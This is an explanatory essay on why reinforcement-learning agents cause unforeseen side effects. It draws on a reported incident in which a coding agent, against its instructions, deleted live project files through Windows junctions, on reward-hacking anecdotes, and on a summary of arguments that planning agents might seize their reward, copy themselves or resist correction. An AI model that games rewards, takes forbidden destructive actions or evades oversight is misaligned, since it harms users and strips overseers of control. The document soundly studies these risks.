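# Unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning: why agents struggle with the unexpected side effects of their own creative actions

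## What are unknown unknowns and side effects for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer sets up to rise when the task goes well. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, walking robots and, more recently, language models that write software. The designer only needs to know how to score the task, not how to do it. The agent searches for methods itself and often finds ones the designer never considered.

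Some of those methods have side effects, which are changes that the task did not call for. Many side effects are harmless, and a designer who foresees a harmful one can often write a penalty for it. The difficult ones are "unknown unknowns", outcomes that nobody anticipated. An effect that the designer of the reward did not foresee may still be among the agent's own predictions of what its actions will do, and the reverse can also happen.

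### The deletion of September 2026

In September 2026 a software developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the claim on 25 September, with "allegedly" in the headline.

The project was software for analysing historical stock option data, and repairing it involved eleven tasks. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test the corrections on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten tasks went without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment called "the mirror", which was a copy of a set of project files.

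*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows features that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These junctions led into the live project. The script followed them and deleted the files it found there, leaving the junctions themselves in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also deleted files from the store where Git, a program that records every version of a project, keeps its history. InternetUA reported that Git could still list thousands of file names afterwards but no longer had the contents. When the script had finished, the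 agent sent the developer a message with the words that gave *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) its title.

This account comes entirely from one person's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both drew on TechRadar's coverage, so the number of reports adds little to the evidence. Antipov noted that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and that the figure of 48,218 live files is the developer's own reading of the log. The developer also admitted having no current copy of the project in a remote repository. The mechanism is easier to believe than the total, since deletion scripts that follow folder links have long been a familiar cause of accidents.

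### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step, an agent takes an action in the environment's current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. One can draw a small MDP as a graph, with states as nodes and actions as arrows between them.

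Reward measures how well things are going at this moment. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards, and the Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect after taking a particular action there. The two fit together in one line:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. An agent with accurate Q-values can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value. This lets it accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

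Some agents also have a world-model, a term used in at least two senses. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses it as another name for the transition function P. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the model is the agent's own understanding of its environment, an optional component meant to mimic how the environment behaves. The second sense is more useful here because an effect can surprise the agent when its predictions differ from the true P. Model-based methods learn or use such predictions, while model-free methods instead learn a policy or Q-values directly from experience.

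An MDP also assumes that the agent observes the whole state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that researchers use a partially observable MDP when part of the state is hidden, and that the ordinary MDP is a special case of this model. In most real settings, part of the state is hidden. For the coding agent, the state included every file on the disk and where every folder actually led. Its actions were commands, its policy was a trained language model, and its world-model was whatever that model had learned about the effects of commands. The agent evidently worked from less than the full state, since 614 of the folders led somewhere other than they seemed to.

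### Side effects and their neighbours

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition of negative side effects that much later work starts from. They arise when a designer writes an objective about one specific task in a large environment, ignores the rest, and so "implicitly expresses indifference" towards things that it may be harmful to change. The paper's example is a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

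Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The straight route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes six and leaves it intact. The straight route earns 10 − 4 = 6 points and the detour earns 10 − 6 = 4, so a well-trained robot breaks the vase to save two steps. Because the reward depends only on delivery and the number of steps, the robot would do the same to save a tenth of a step, or if the vase were a person's laptop.

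A penalty for breaking the vase addresses only that one side effect. Amodei and colleagues point out that the agent could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and that a designer may not be able to identify and penalise every possible disruption. They suggest that unlisted changes are likely to do harm on average, because the present state of a room or a hard disk may already reflect what people want, and a disturbance tends to move it away from that. They add that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

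In reward hacking, the agent earns the reward while defeating the purpose of the task. A cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it can't see any. With a side effect, the agent completes the task but harms something else, as when the robot delivers the box and causes damage along the way. Both problems come from the objective, so Amodei and colleagues stress that they would persist even with perfect learning and infinite data.

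More learning does help against unsafe exploration, where an agent does damage while finding out what its actions do. The cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but not by touching a wet mop to an electrical outlet. It would also help to learn more when the surroundings change between training and use, such as when a robot applies habits it learned in an office to a factory floor. In both cases, the designer may have written the correct objective, and the damage comes from what the agent has not learned.

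Under this classification, the deletion of the files is closer to the wet mop example than to the vase example. Amodei and colleagues suggest that designers should usually write down something closer to "do the task, subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The developer had explicitly stated such a constraint, but the files were deleted anyway. Their loss was still a side effect in the broader sense of a change that the task did not require.

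### Known and unknown unknowns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) proposed reserving the word "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind we can't. An insurer with records of ten thousand house fires faces risk in Knight's sense. A merchant opening the first shop of its kind in a new country has no such records, so any estimate of the shop's chance of success is closer to a guess than a measurement.

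*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) matches Knight's concept of risk to known unknowns, where one doesn't know what will happen but knows the possibilities and can estimate their chances. It matches Knightian uncertainty to unknown unknowns, which are possibilities so different from past experience that they are difficult or impossible to anticipate, though they may look obvious in hindsight. The paper also describes unknown knowns, meaning knowledge that a person or system holds only implicitly.

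The two pairs match closely but not perfectly. Knight defined true uncertainty as involving outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure, but people can often name those outcomes. A designer may realise that the vase could be an heirloom without knowing how likely that is. A designer who never thought about vases is worse off, because they have no outcome whose probability they could even guess. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, give the example of the wheel. Nobody could discuss the probability of its invention beforehand, because describing that event would have meant inventing the wheel.

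Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. This may be good enough for modelling how people bet, but it helps less with side effects, because it covers only the events someone can conceive of. A person can set aside five per cent for "something else", but cannot work out how much harm it would do, or which action would avoid it, without some idea of what it includes. The problem is even clearer for a computer program. As Lehman and colleagues point out, Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in, need a set of hypotheses to calculate over, and an event outside that set gets no probability of its own. They also argue that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning rules such events out from the start.

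### Two questions and four cases

A side effect can be unknown to the designer, to the agent, or to both. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of c points for breaking the vase, and the agent's world-model gives a probability p that the straight route will break it. The straight route is now worth 6 − pc and the detour is still worth 4, so the robot goes round only if pc is greater than 2. If the designer never thought of the vase, c is in effect zero. If the agent's world-model contains no fragile objects, p is in effect zero. Either zero is enough to make the robot go straight ahead, so raising the penalty or improving the world-model won't help while the other value is still zero.

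For any side effect, it helps to ask whether the designer foresaw it and whether the agent's world-model predicts it. The table below shows the combinations of answers, which are not an established taxonomy.

| | Designer foresaw the effect | Designer did not foresee the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's world-model predicts it** | A vase with a penalty attached. The robot goes round it if the penalty is large enough. | A vase that nobody listed. The robot's model predicts the fall, and the fall costs nothing. |
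| **Agent's world-model does not predict it** | A wet mop in an electrical outlet. Any adult could have warned of it, but the robot has never tried it. | An office robot cleans a factory machine with its usual fluid, which reacts with a residue that nobody knew was there. |

The upper left cell is an ordinary engineering problem of getting the size of the penalty right. In the upper right, only the designer is unaware of the effect, as in the vase example from Amodei and colleagues. This is an odd sort of unknown unknown, because the agent predicts the harm but the prediction doesn't affect what it does. In the lower left, only the agent is unaware of the effect, and in the lower right, both are.

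A model-free agent makes no explicit predictions, so it is always in the lower row. It can still learn to go round the vase, but only after breaking some vases and losing points for them. This does little harm in a simulator but more when the vases are real.

The deleted files almost certainly belong in the lower row too. According to SC Media UK's summary, the agent treated the junctions as actual folders. If that had been correct, the script would have deleted only the old mirror. The agent's message afterwards also supports this classification. It described the result as breakage without prompting from the developer, so the agent seems to have had an adequate standard for judging the harm but failed to predict it. This is an inference from a single account of the agent's behaviour.

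The column is harder to settle because it depends on how finely one describes the effect. The developer must have foreseen damage to the original files, because the agent was instructed to leave them alone, but probably did not foresee a cleanup script following a junction. Anthropic, which trained the model and built the tool, also counts as a designer. It too had foreseen this general kind of harm, since Claude Code's documentation describes a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach, though Antipov noted that the built-in version does not work on Windows without an added Linux component. The lower left cell therefore fits best, because people had foreseen the outcome, though probably not the route to it, and the agent's world-model did not predict it.

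The danger may not even have been unknown to the agent. Junctions are a documented feature of Windows, and a language model trained on a large share of the public internet has very probably learned what they are. If the developer had asked, the agent might well have explained them correctly. That would make the danger an unknown known in Lehman and colleagues' sense, knowledge that the system had but did not use when it wrote the script. A sterner instruction would probably have changed little, because the script must have appeared to delete only the mirror and so to comply already. A trial run that counted the files before deleting any would have returned 55,550, although the mirror held only 7,332.

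## Why do capable agents find actions that nobody foresaw?

The agent in the September 2026 incident deleted the files with a script it had written because the existing one could not do the job. Improvisation like this is much of what makes reinforcement learning useful. Both the improvisation and many of the unwelcome surprises result from how agents search for actions and choose between them.

### Search without a preference for the familiar

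An untrained agent acts more or less at random. The training algorithm makes a sequence of actions more likely when it earns more reward than usual and less likely when it earns less. The agent then tries variations on its new policy, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The algorithm never compares the result with what a person would have done. The designer's expectations affect the outcome only if they are reflected in the reward, the set of available actions, the environment or the training examples.

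The best-known example comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", which Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, as saying that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Silver explains that the program makes a small discovery, adopts it and builds on it, millions of times over. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, first rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which scored better.

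Reading the code in advance would not have revealed any of this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. A designer can understand every line of a training algorithm and still not know what it will find.

### Variables missing from the reward

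Suppose a warehouse robot carries a crate of glassware down a 16-metre aisle. It earns 20 points for arriving and loses one point per second, so at a speed of v metres per second it earns 20 − 16/v. The jolting does v² points of damage, which the designer has left out of the reward. With the damage counted, the best speed is 2 metres per second, at which the robot earns 12 points and does 4 points of damage. But the robot's reward keeps rising with speed, so training pushes it towards its top speed. If that is 8 metres per second, it earns 18 points and does 64 points of damage.

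The robot goes to the extreme because nothing in the reward limits the speed. Going from 7 to 8 metres per second gains it only about 0.3 points and adds 15 points of damage, but the reward counts only the gain. The robot pushes a missing variable to an extreme only when that variable affects the score. It has no reason to repaint the crate, for example, because the colour doesn't affect how fast the crate arrives.

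OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case from a web game called CoastRunners. Most human players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The reward covered neither finishing the race nor keeping the boat intact, and the agent did neither. Dharna and colleagues add that nobody could have predicted this from the reward alone, since the same scoring rule might have worked on a course without a lagoon.

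CoastRunners is a case of reward hacking, because the agent failed at the race. Dharna and colleagues also report a true side effect, from an agent trained to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center. A tokamak is a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, used in nuclear fusion research. The agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed physicists who had doubted it was possible. But it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, in case something broke.

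Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, said that a human engineer would never have used those coils, but the agent did not have that knowledge. Dharna and colleagues count such forgotten assumptions as unknown unknowns. "Unknown known" is a better term, since the physicists understood the danger but nobody had thought to write it down.

### The optimizer's curse

Even with the right reward, an agent has to estimate the value of actions it hasn't tried, and picking the action with the highest estimate introduces a bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than they estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

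Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the option with the highest estimate (the pick) to the option with the highest true value (the best option). The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the estimate minus the true value is at least as large for the pick as for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best option, so it must average zero or more for the pick.

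Suppose an agent has a safe action that it knows is worth 1, and 100 novel actions that are all truly worth 0. It estimates the value of each novel action with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. This is half the expected distance between the highest and lowest of the 100 estimates, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives as 5.015. The table shows how this overestimate grows with the number of options.

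| Novel actions considered | Average highest estimate | Chance that at least one looks better than the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.999% |

With 100 novel actions, the chance that every estimate falls below 1 is 0.8413^100, or about one in 32 million. The agent will almost always pass over the safe action for one with an estimated value of about 2.5 and a true value of zero. In this example, an agent that can think of more options does worse.

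The agent corrects this mistake by trying the actions it overrated. If one attempt reveals what an action is worth, the agent will try the novel actions it rated above 1, about 16 on average, before it goes back to the safe one. These attempts do little harm in a simulator, but they can do great harm where the agent cannot undo what it has done.

The example is deliberately harsh, because all the novel actions are equally worthless. If their true values also vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 100 estimates averages about 3.5, and the action it belongs to is worth about 1.8 on average. The agent still expects twice what it will get, but it is now right to prefer that action to the safe one. Correlated errors also weaken the curse, as Smith and Winkler point out. If all 100 estimates shared a single error, the agent would go wrong only 16 per cent of the time,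 the same as with one novel action.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The right prior would cut every estimate to 0 when the novel actions are all worthless, and would halve the estimates when the actions' true values vary. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. This is a serious difficulty for an agent considering actions unlike any it has tried, because it has little experience of how good such actions tend to be.

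An agent can also find and exploit errors in its own world-model. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict how the video game Doom unfolds, then trained an agent in the predicted game. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made their fireballs vanish as they formed. None of this was possible in the real game. The researchers explained that such policies usually lead to states far from the model's training data, where the model's predictions are wrong.

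So far the curse only concerns costs that the reward would register. It also applies to designers if we treat the reward as an imperfect estimate of what they want. Out of a great many policies, the one with the highest reward is likely to be worth less to the designer than its reward indicates.

### Two collections of surprises

Most of the evidence that agents find unforeseen actions in practice comes from anecdotes. A 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues covers digital evolution, in which a computer copies candidate designs with random changes, usually keeps those that score best on some test, and repeats. The editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and sorted them into four groups: badly specified tests, the discovery of software bugs, results better than the researchers expected, and solutions that resemble those in nature. In one case, Karl Sims wanted to evolve creatures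 that walked fast, so he selected them for the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. Some evolved to be tall and rigid, and got their speed by falling over.

*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, extends the idea to machine learning in general. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented and ten from public sources such as interviews and papers. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They posted this call on social media and to their professional networks, and also approached researchers who had told them suitable stories before. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave.

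The anecdotes fall into five overlapping categories. The first is superhuman performance, mainly in games. The second covers agents that exploit a scoring rule, and the third covers agents that exploit a weakness in their environment. The fourth covers systems built on large pretrained models, which show many of the same failures. The fifth is scientific discovery.

Simulations of humanoid robots normally restart when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, because a robot that has fallen over rarely learns anything useful. In one anecdote, Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule because they wanted to find as many different gaits as possible. Their algorithm sorted gaits by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that no gait could score zero for both feet, because a robot needs its feet to walk. But the robot immediately fell over and learned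 to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The restart rule was meant only to save time and make learning easier, but it had also been excluding this solution.

In another recent example, Martin Klissarov and colleagues set an agent the task of reaching the Oracle, a character in the 1987 dungeon game NetHack who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent was recorded as succeeding in an unprecedented 40 per cent of attempts, but the researchers found that it was staying on the first level and hunting for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster's appearance changes at each step. Often, one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. The researchers had built the agent's reward from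 a language model's assessments of progress in NetHack. They suspected that this led the agent to explore more deeply than earlier agents, which had not found the trick.

### What the anecdotes can support

We can't use either collection to estimate how often agents behave unexpectedly, because both gathered surprising cases without counting the training runs that went as planned. Twenty-six surprises could have come from a hundred runs or from ten million. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". This may well be true, but a call for surprising stories could have produced much the same collection even if such behaviour were rare.

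Anecdotes are better evidence for narrower claims. One well-documented case is enough to refute the idea that agents can only repeat what people have shown them. A case can also show how a surprise came about, if the researchers traced the cause as they did in NetHack. Similar tricks also turn up with different algorithms. In an earlier evolutionary experiment, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and travelled without using its feet, which makes it less likely that the humanoid's behaviour was a quirk of one training method.

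It is less clear that more capable agents produce more surprises, because greater skill may remove some while adding others. The NetHack case suggests that more capable agents do produce more, but Dharna and colleagues also describe a Minecraft agent that learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. This earned the reward for the item but left the agent with nothing it could use. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games did not do this, perhaps because it had learned the basic steps of crafting more thoroughly. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent good enough to reach the larger rewards later in the game will abandon the trick, since fake tools are useless there.

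The anecdotes also mostly show what the researchers failed to foresee. They rarely record what the agent's own world model predicted, if it had one. Even the researchers' surprise is hard to judge afterwards. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened.

### Agents that plan

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that unforeseen actions will become much more dangerous as agents get better at planning. Byrnes is responding to a paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect, as he does, that a new generation of agents will learn mainly from their own experience rather than from human data. The argument concerns agents that use a learned world-model to predict where a plan would lead and a learned value function to judge whether that would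 be good.

Training reliably aligns the value function with the reward only in the kinds of situation the agent has already met. An inventive plan leads to a new kind of situation, where the value function may rate highly something that the reward would penalize. The reward corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan. Byrnes points out that this would be too late if the agent had, for example, copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

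Better planners can also find more ways to exploit mistakes in the reward. Silver and Sutton propose that users' goals and feedback should shape the reward. If someone asked to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and number of steps. Byrnes replies that the agent could then take the person's step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. Developers currently deal with such problems by watching what the agent does, changing the reward or the environment, and retraining the agent. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as another obstacle to get around.

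One commenter on the post suggested that developers might have to solve this problem before they could build extremely capable agents, because an agent that exploits its reward would write research papers that look convincing but don't work. Byrnes answered that people can wait to give the reward until they are sure the work succeeded, which would be enough to produce profitable agents but would not stop a sufficiently powerful one from seizing control of the reward. The commenter thought that so much human checking would destroy most of the value of automation. They disagreed partly about how easily people can check work they could not have done themselves.

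Another commenter doubted that training must produce an agent that reasons about reward, since it might instead produce a bundle of habits and aversions, as it seems to in people. Byrnes thought the argument would hold either way, but narrowed it for agents that learn continuously. Each new thing stops being new once such an agent has tried it, so the agent will not spend most of its time in unfamiliar situations. The exceptions are irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately avoids exploring.

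This makes the argument more plausible, because it now requires only a single irreversible mistake, not agents that are wrong most of the time. The deleted files show that an agent doesn't have to be hostile or especially brilliant to make such a mistake. The more dramatic predictions, that agents will deceive their developers and resist correction, are based on reasoning about future systems rather than on experiments. Byrnes distinguishes those systems from the language models of 2025, which learned most of their behaviour from human text.

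### Discovery and damage

Silver and Sutton look forward to agents with effective strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes agrees that such strategies make agents more capable but considers them bad for safety, and calls these effects "two sides of the same coin". The last group of anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* shows what we would lose by preventing such strategies.

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn was using a program to design experiments in quantum optics. It was a search algorithm rather than a reinforcement learning agent, but it also kept whatever scored well. It combined virtual lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory parts, calculated what each arrangement would produce, and added the useful arrangements to its stock of parts. Krenn wanted complex forms of entanglement, a quantum connection that makes the properties of separate particles match. If a pair of photons has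 three-dimensional entanglement, for example, both may be red, both green or both blue. Krenn expected two crystals, each producing one such pair, to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

A week later, the program had found an arrangement with ten. It had lined up the paths of the photons so that all of them could have come from either crystal, and this uncertainty about their source provided something extra to entangle. Krenn and the physicist Anton Zeilinger took several days to work this out. The arrangement relied on a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know and nobody had connected with entanglement. The team then extended the idea by hand, and other groups have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

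Both Krenn's program and the tokamak agent used equipment in a way that its owners had not considered. The program only produced a design, which physicists could study before anyone built it, whereas the agent's actions put strain on a real machine. Limiting the search to familiar actions would probably have prevented both results. The tokamak team would have lost little, since the retrained agent still controlled the plasma after they took away the extra coils, but Krenn would not have got past nine dimensions.

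## Does the mathematics of reinforcement learning allow for the unforeseen?

Krenn's program surprised physicists with a new arrangement of parts that they had listed for it. The mathematics of reinforcement learning is well suited to surprises of this kind, because a short list of parts can yield more combinations than anyone could look through, but it is less suited to outcomes that are missing from the list.

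### The closed world of an MDP

An MDP starts with a set of states and a set of actions, and everything else in it is defined in terms of them. The transition probabilities for each action add up to 1 over the listed states, so no probability is left for an unlisted state, and only listed states have values. Suppose the designer of the box-carrying robot describes a state by the positions of the robot and the box. When the vase breaks, the MDP represents only the robot's move to its next position. The sum in the equation for Q-values contains no term for a broken vase, however much data the robot collects.

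In practice, the designer decides which features of the world matter before learning begins. A set of states could in principle cover every possible arrangement of the room, but nobody could write out such a set, and no agent could learn a value for each state.

Lehman and colleagues point to other ways in which the standard mathematics assumes a closed world. The transition probabilities usually stay fixed, and the agent is assumed to work in the same world it trained in. Experience also comes in episodes, each of which starts afresh. A robot might finish each delivery a little faster by always turning left, which wears out one of its motors. If every training episode begins with a new motor, the wear never affects later episodes, but outside training the robot keeps the same motor from one delivery to the next.

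Discounting gives distant effects very little weight, even within a single long episode. With γ at 0.99, a loss of 1,000 points that comes 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.04 points now. Some algorithms avoid this by maximising the average reward per step. But according to Lehman and colleagues, the theory behind them often relies on ergodicity, an assumption that rules out failures from which the agent can't recover.

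Researchers have loosened many of these assumptions. In a bounded-parameter MDP, for instance, the designer gives a range for each probability instead of an exact figure. In meta-learning, an agent trains on a distribution of tasks so that it can adapt quickly to another task from the same distribution. Lehman and colleagues object that somebody still has to specify the ranges or the distribution. They argue that a well-trained meta-learning agent given a supposedly new task takes a few actions to identify which familiar kind of task it is, then carries out the solution it already has. It may never have had to solve a task unlike all the others.

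### Bayesian learning and the missing hypothesis

A Bayesian agent keeps track of its own uncertainty, but it can only shift probability among the hypotheses it already has. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the strongest guarantees for Bayesian reinforcement learning require those hypotheses to include the true environment or a close enough model of it. If they include neither, the agent can become confident of something false.

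*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives an example that can be pictured as a slot machine with two levers. The agent is certain that one lever pays 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both pay 50 per cent. If the agent favours the right lever, its results come to look like those of the worse lever, so it switches to the left, where the same thing happens. If it starts with odds of 18 to 1 that the right lever is better, ten wins in twenty pulls of that lever bring the odds to about even. The agent will go on switching for ever, and it can't learn from any single result that both hypotheses are wrong, because wins and losses are possible under either.

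A false belief can also last because the agent never tests it. In another of their examples, a tribe believes that the sun rises only because they perform a ritual every morning. They never miss a day, so every sunrise is consistent with their belief.

Their third example is an unforeseen side effect. In a much-told story, a governor in British India offers a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. Many of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. In the mathematical version, the governor's model leaves out breeding. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces the bounty and gets −5.

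The governor had given a probability of zero to an increase in snakes, so he cannot use Bayes' rule to revise his beliefs when one occurs. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent further sets of beliefs to fall back on after it observes something it had considered impossible. The governor's fallback beliefs happen to be true, and he withdraws the bounty. A real governor would have to realize on his own that people might breed snakes, and would probably do so only after the snakes had escaped.

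### Optimising against an incomplete model

Lehman and colleagues argue that optimising hard can make the problem worse. They give the example of an aeroplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination, which saves a little on a normal flight but leaves nothing for an emergency.

Suppose the flights in a training simulator never need more than 10 tonnes of fuel, and the agent loses one point for each spare tonne. A half-trained agent might still load 13 tonnes. A fully trained one loads exactly 10 and scores three points more. On a real flight, a kind of storm that nobody put in the simulator closes the airport, and the diversion raises the fuel needed to 12 tonnes. Only the half-trained agent has enough fuel to land safely. Further training removed the reserve because in the simulator it only lowered the score.

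Their historical example is the mortgage crisis of 2007. Lenders relied on models in which defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and optimised against those models as if they captured the true risk. Something similar could happen when a company deploys many copies of one policy. If hundreds of self-driving cars encounter the same rare weather on the same day, they may all fail at once, even though each looked safe on its own in training.

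The fuel example shows that optimisation can increase fragility, but not how often it does. The half-trained agent had spare fuel by luck, and it probably flies worse in other ways. More training also teaches skills that help in new situations. Lehman and colleagues support their claim with analogies rather than an experiment. Their claim is most convincing for safety margins, which reduce reward on every training run and may never be needed in any of them.

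They call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect a wide range of problems, add others they imagine might arise, train a single policy on all of them, and deploy it hoping it will generalise. When testers find a new failure, the developers add it to the collection and train again. The alternative, "diversify-and-filter", keeps many different solutions going at once, drops those that fail as new problems arise, and produces variations on the survivors, so nobody has to describe the next problem in advance. Evolution works this way, and markets and science largely do too.

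Evolution can produce species that thrive in environments they did not evolve in. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and flourished there. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary evolutionary algorithms do not offer an easy way to get the same result, because most of them optimise for a fixed test and soon lose their diversity.

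The mussels also show that something can be robust in this way without being safe. They crowded out native species and clogged water pipes, so for the lakes' other users, their success was the harmful side effect. A filter that keeps whatever survives protects the agent but not its surroundings. It also works by letting failures happen. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where a search for diverse behaviour can serve as a test, but it is much less acceptable when the agent is working with someone's only copy of their files.

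### Can a large enough model cover everything?

In one sense, Friedman's view that people act as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event fits machines well. A neural network produces an output for any input it can receive, even a picture of something absent from its training data. But Lehman and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect sensible outputs far from that data. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. If a new species resembled several edible ones, the network might well classify it as edible, whereas a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is new.

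A more ambitious reply is to put every world a computer program could generate on the list. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does this in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter later based a theoretical agent called AIXI on the same idea. Roughly, each extra bit in the shortest program for a world halves its prior probability, so every computable world starts with a probability above zero.

No computer can carry out the full calculation, so any agent that people can build has to use a smaller class. Aryal and colleagues add that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so we should not expect any manageable class to include a complete description of the world. Even the ideal agent could learn some things too late. Suppose a world in which a certain cable powers a hospital takes 20 more bits to describe than one in which it powers nothing. The agent would start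 with odds of about a million to one against the cable powering the hospital, and might discover its mistake by cutting it. The prior also contains no information about which outcomes people would mind, so it could remedy only the agent's ignorance, not the designer's.

Aryal and colleagues instead use an approach called infra-Bayesianism. Their agent can hold several hypotheses without giving them relative probabilities, and it chooses the action with the best worst case among them. Its worst-case regret, the most it fell short of the best possible reward, was lower than that of classical agents. So far they have tested it only on simple problems with a few outcomes and no changing state. The agent doesn't need exact probabilities, but it can only guard against a worst case that its hypotheses include.

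The reply with the most practical evidence is that large networks generalise well when trained on enough data. Lehman and colleagues accept that this has let language models handle a remarkable range of tasks, and note that the models' training data probably even includes writing about unknown unknowns, such as Knight's own work. Their counterexamples include invented references and difficulty with the ARC prize puzzles, which test whether a system can learn new skills. They described such failures as a moving target in January 2025, and by late 2026 those examples provide little evidence about the limits of scale.

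A narrower objection is that success in many new situations does not guarantee success in the next, especially if that one is harder to reverse. Scale may also improve the agent more than the system that judges it. Many language models train on scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would prefer. Lehman and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that a truly original solution may be too unlike the reward model's training data for the reward model to score it properly.

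### Agents whose list can grow

Lehman and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully formalise unknown unknowns, since measuring an agent's robustness to them seems to require anticipating them. But one can describe how an agent should react after it discovers something new. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called "reverse Bayesianism".

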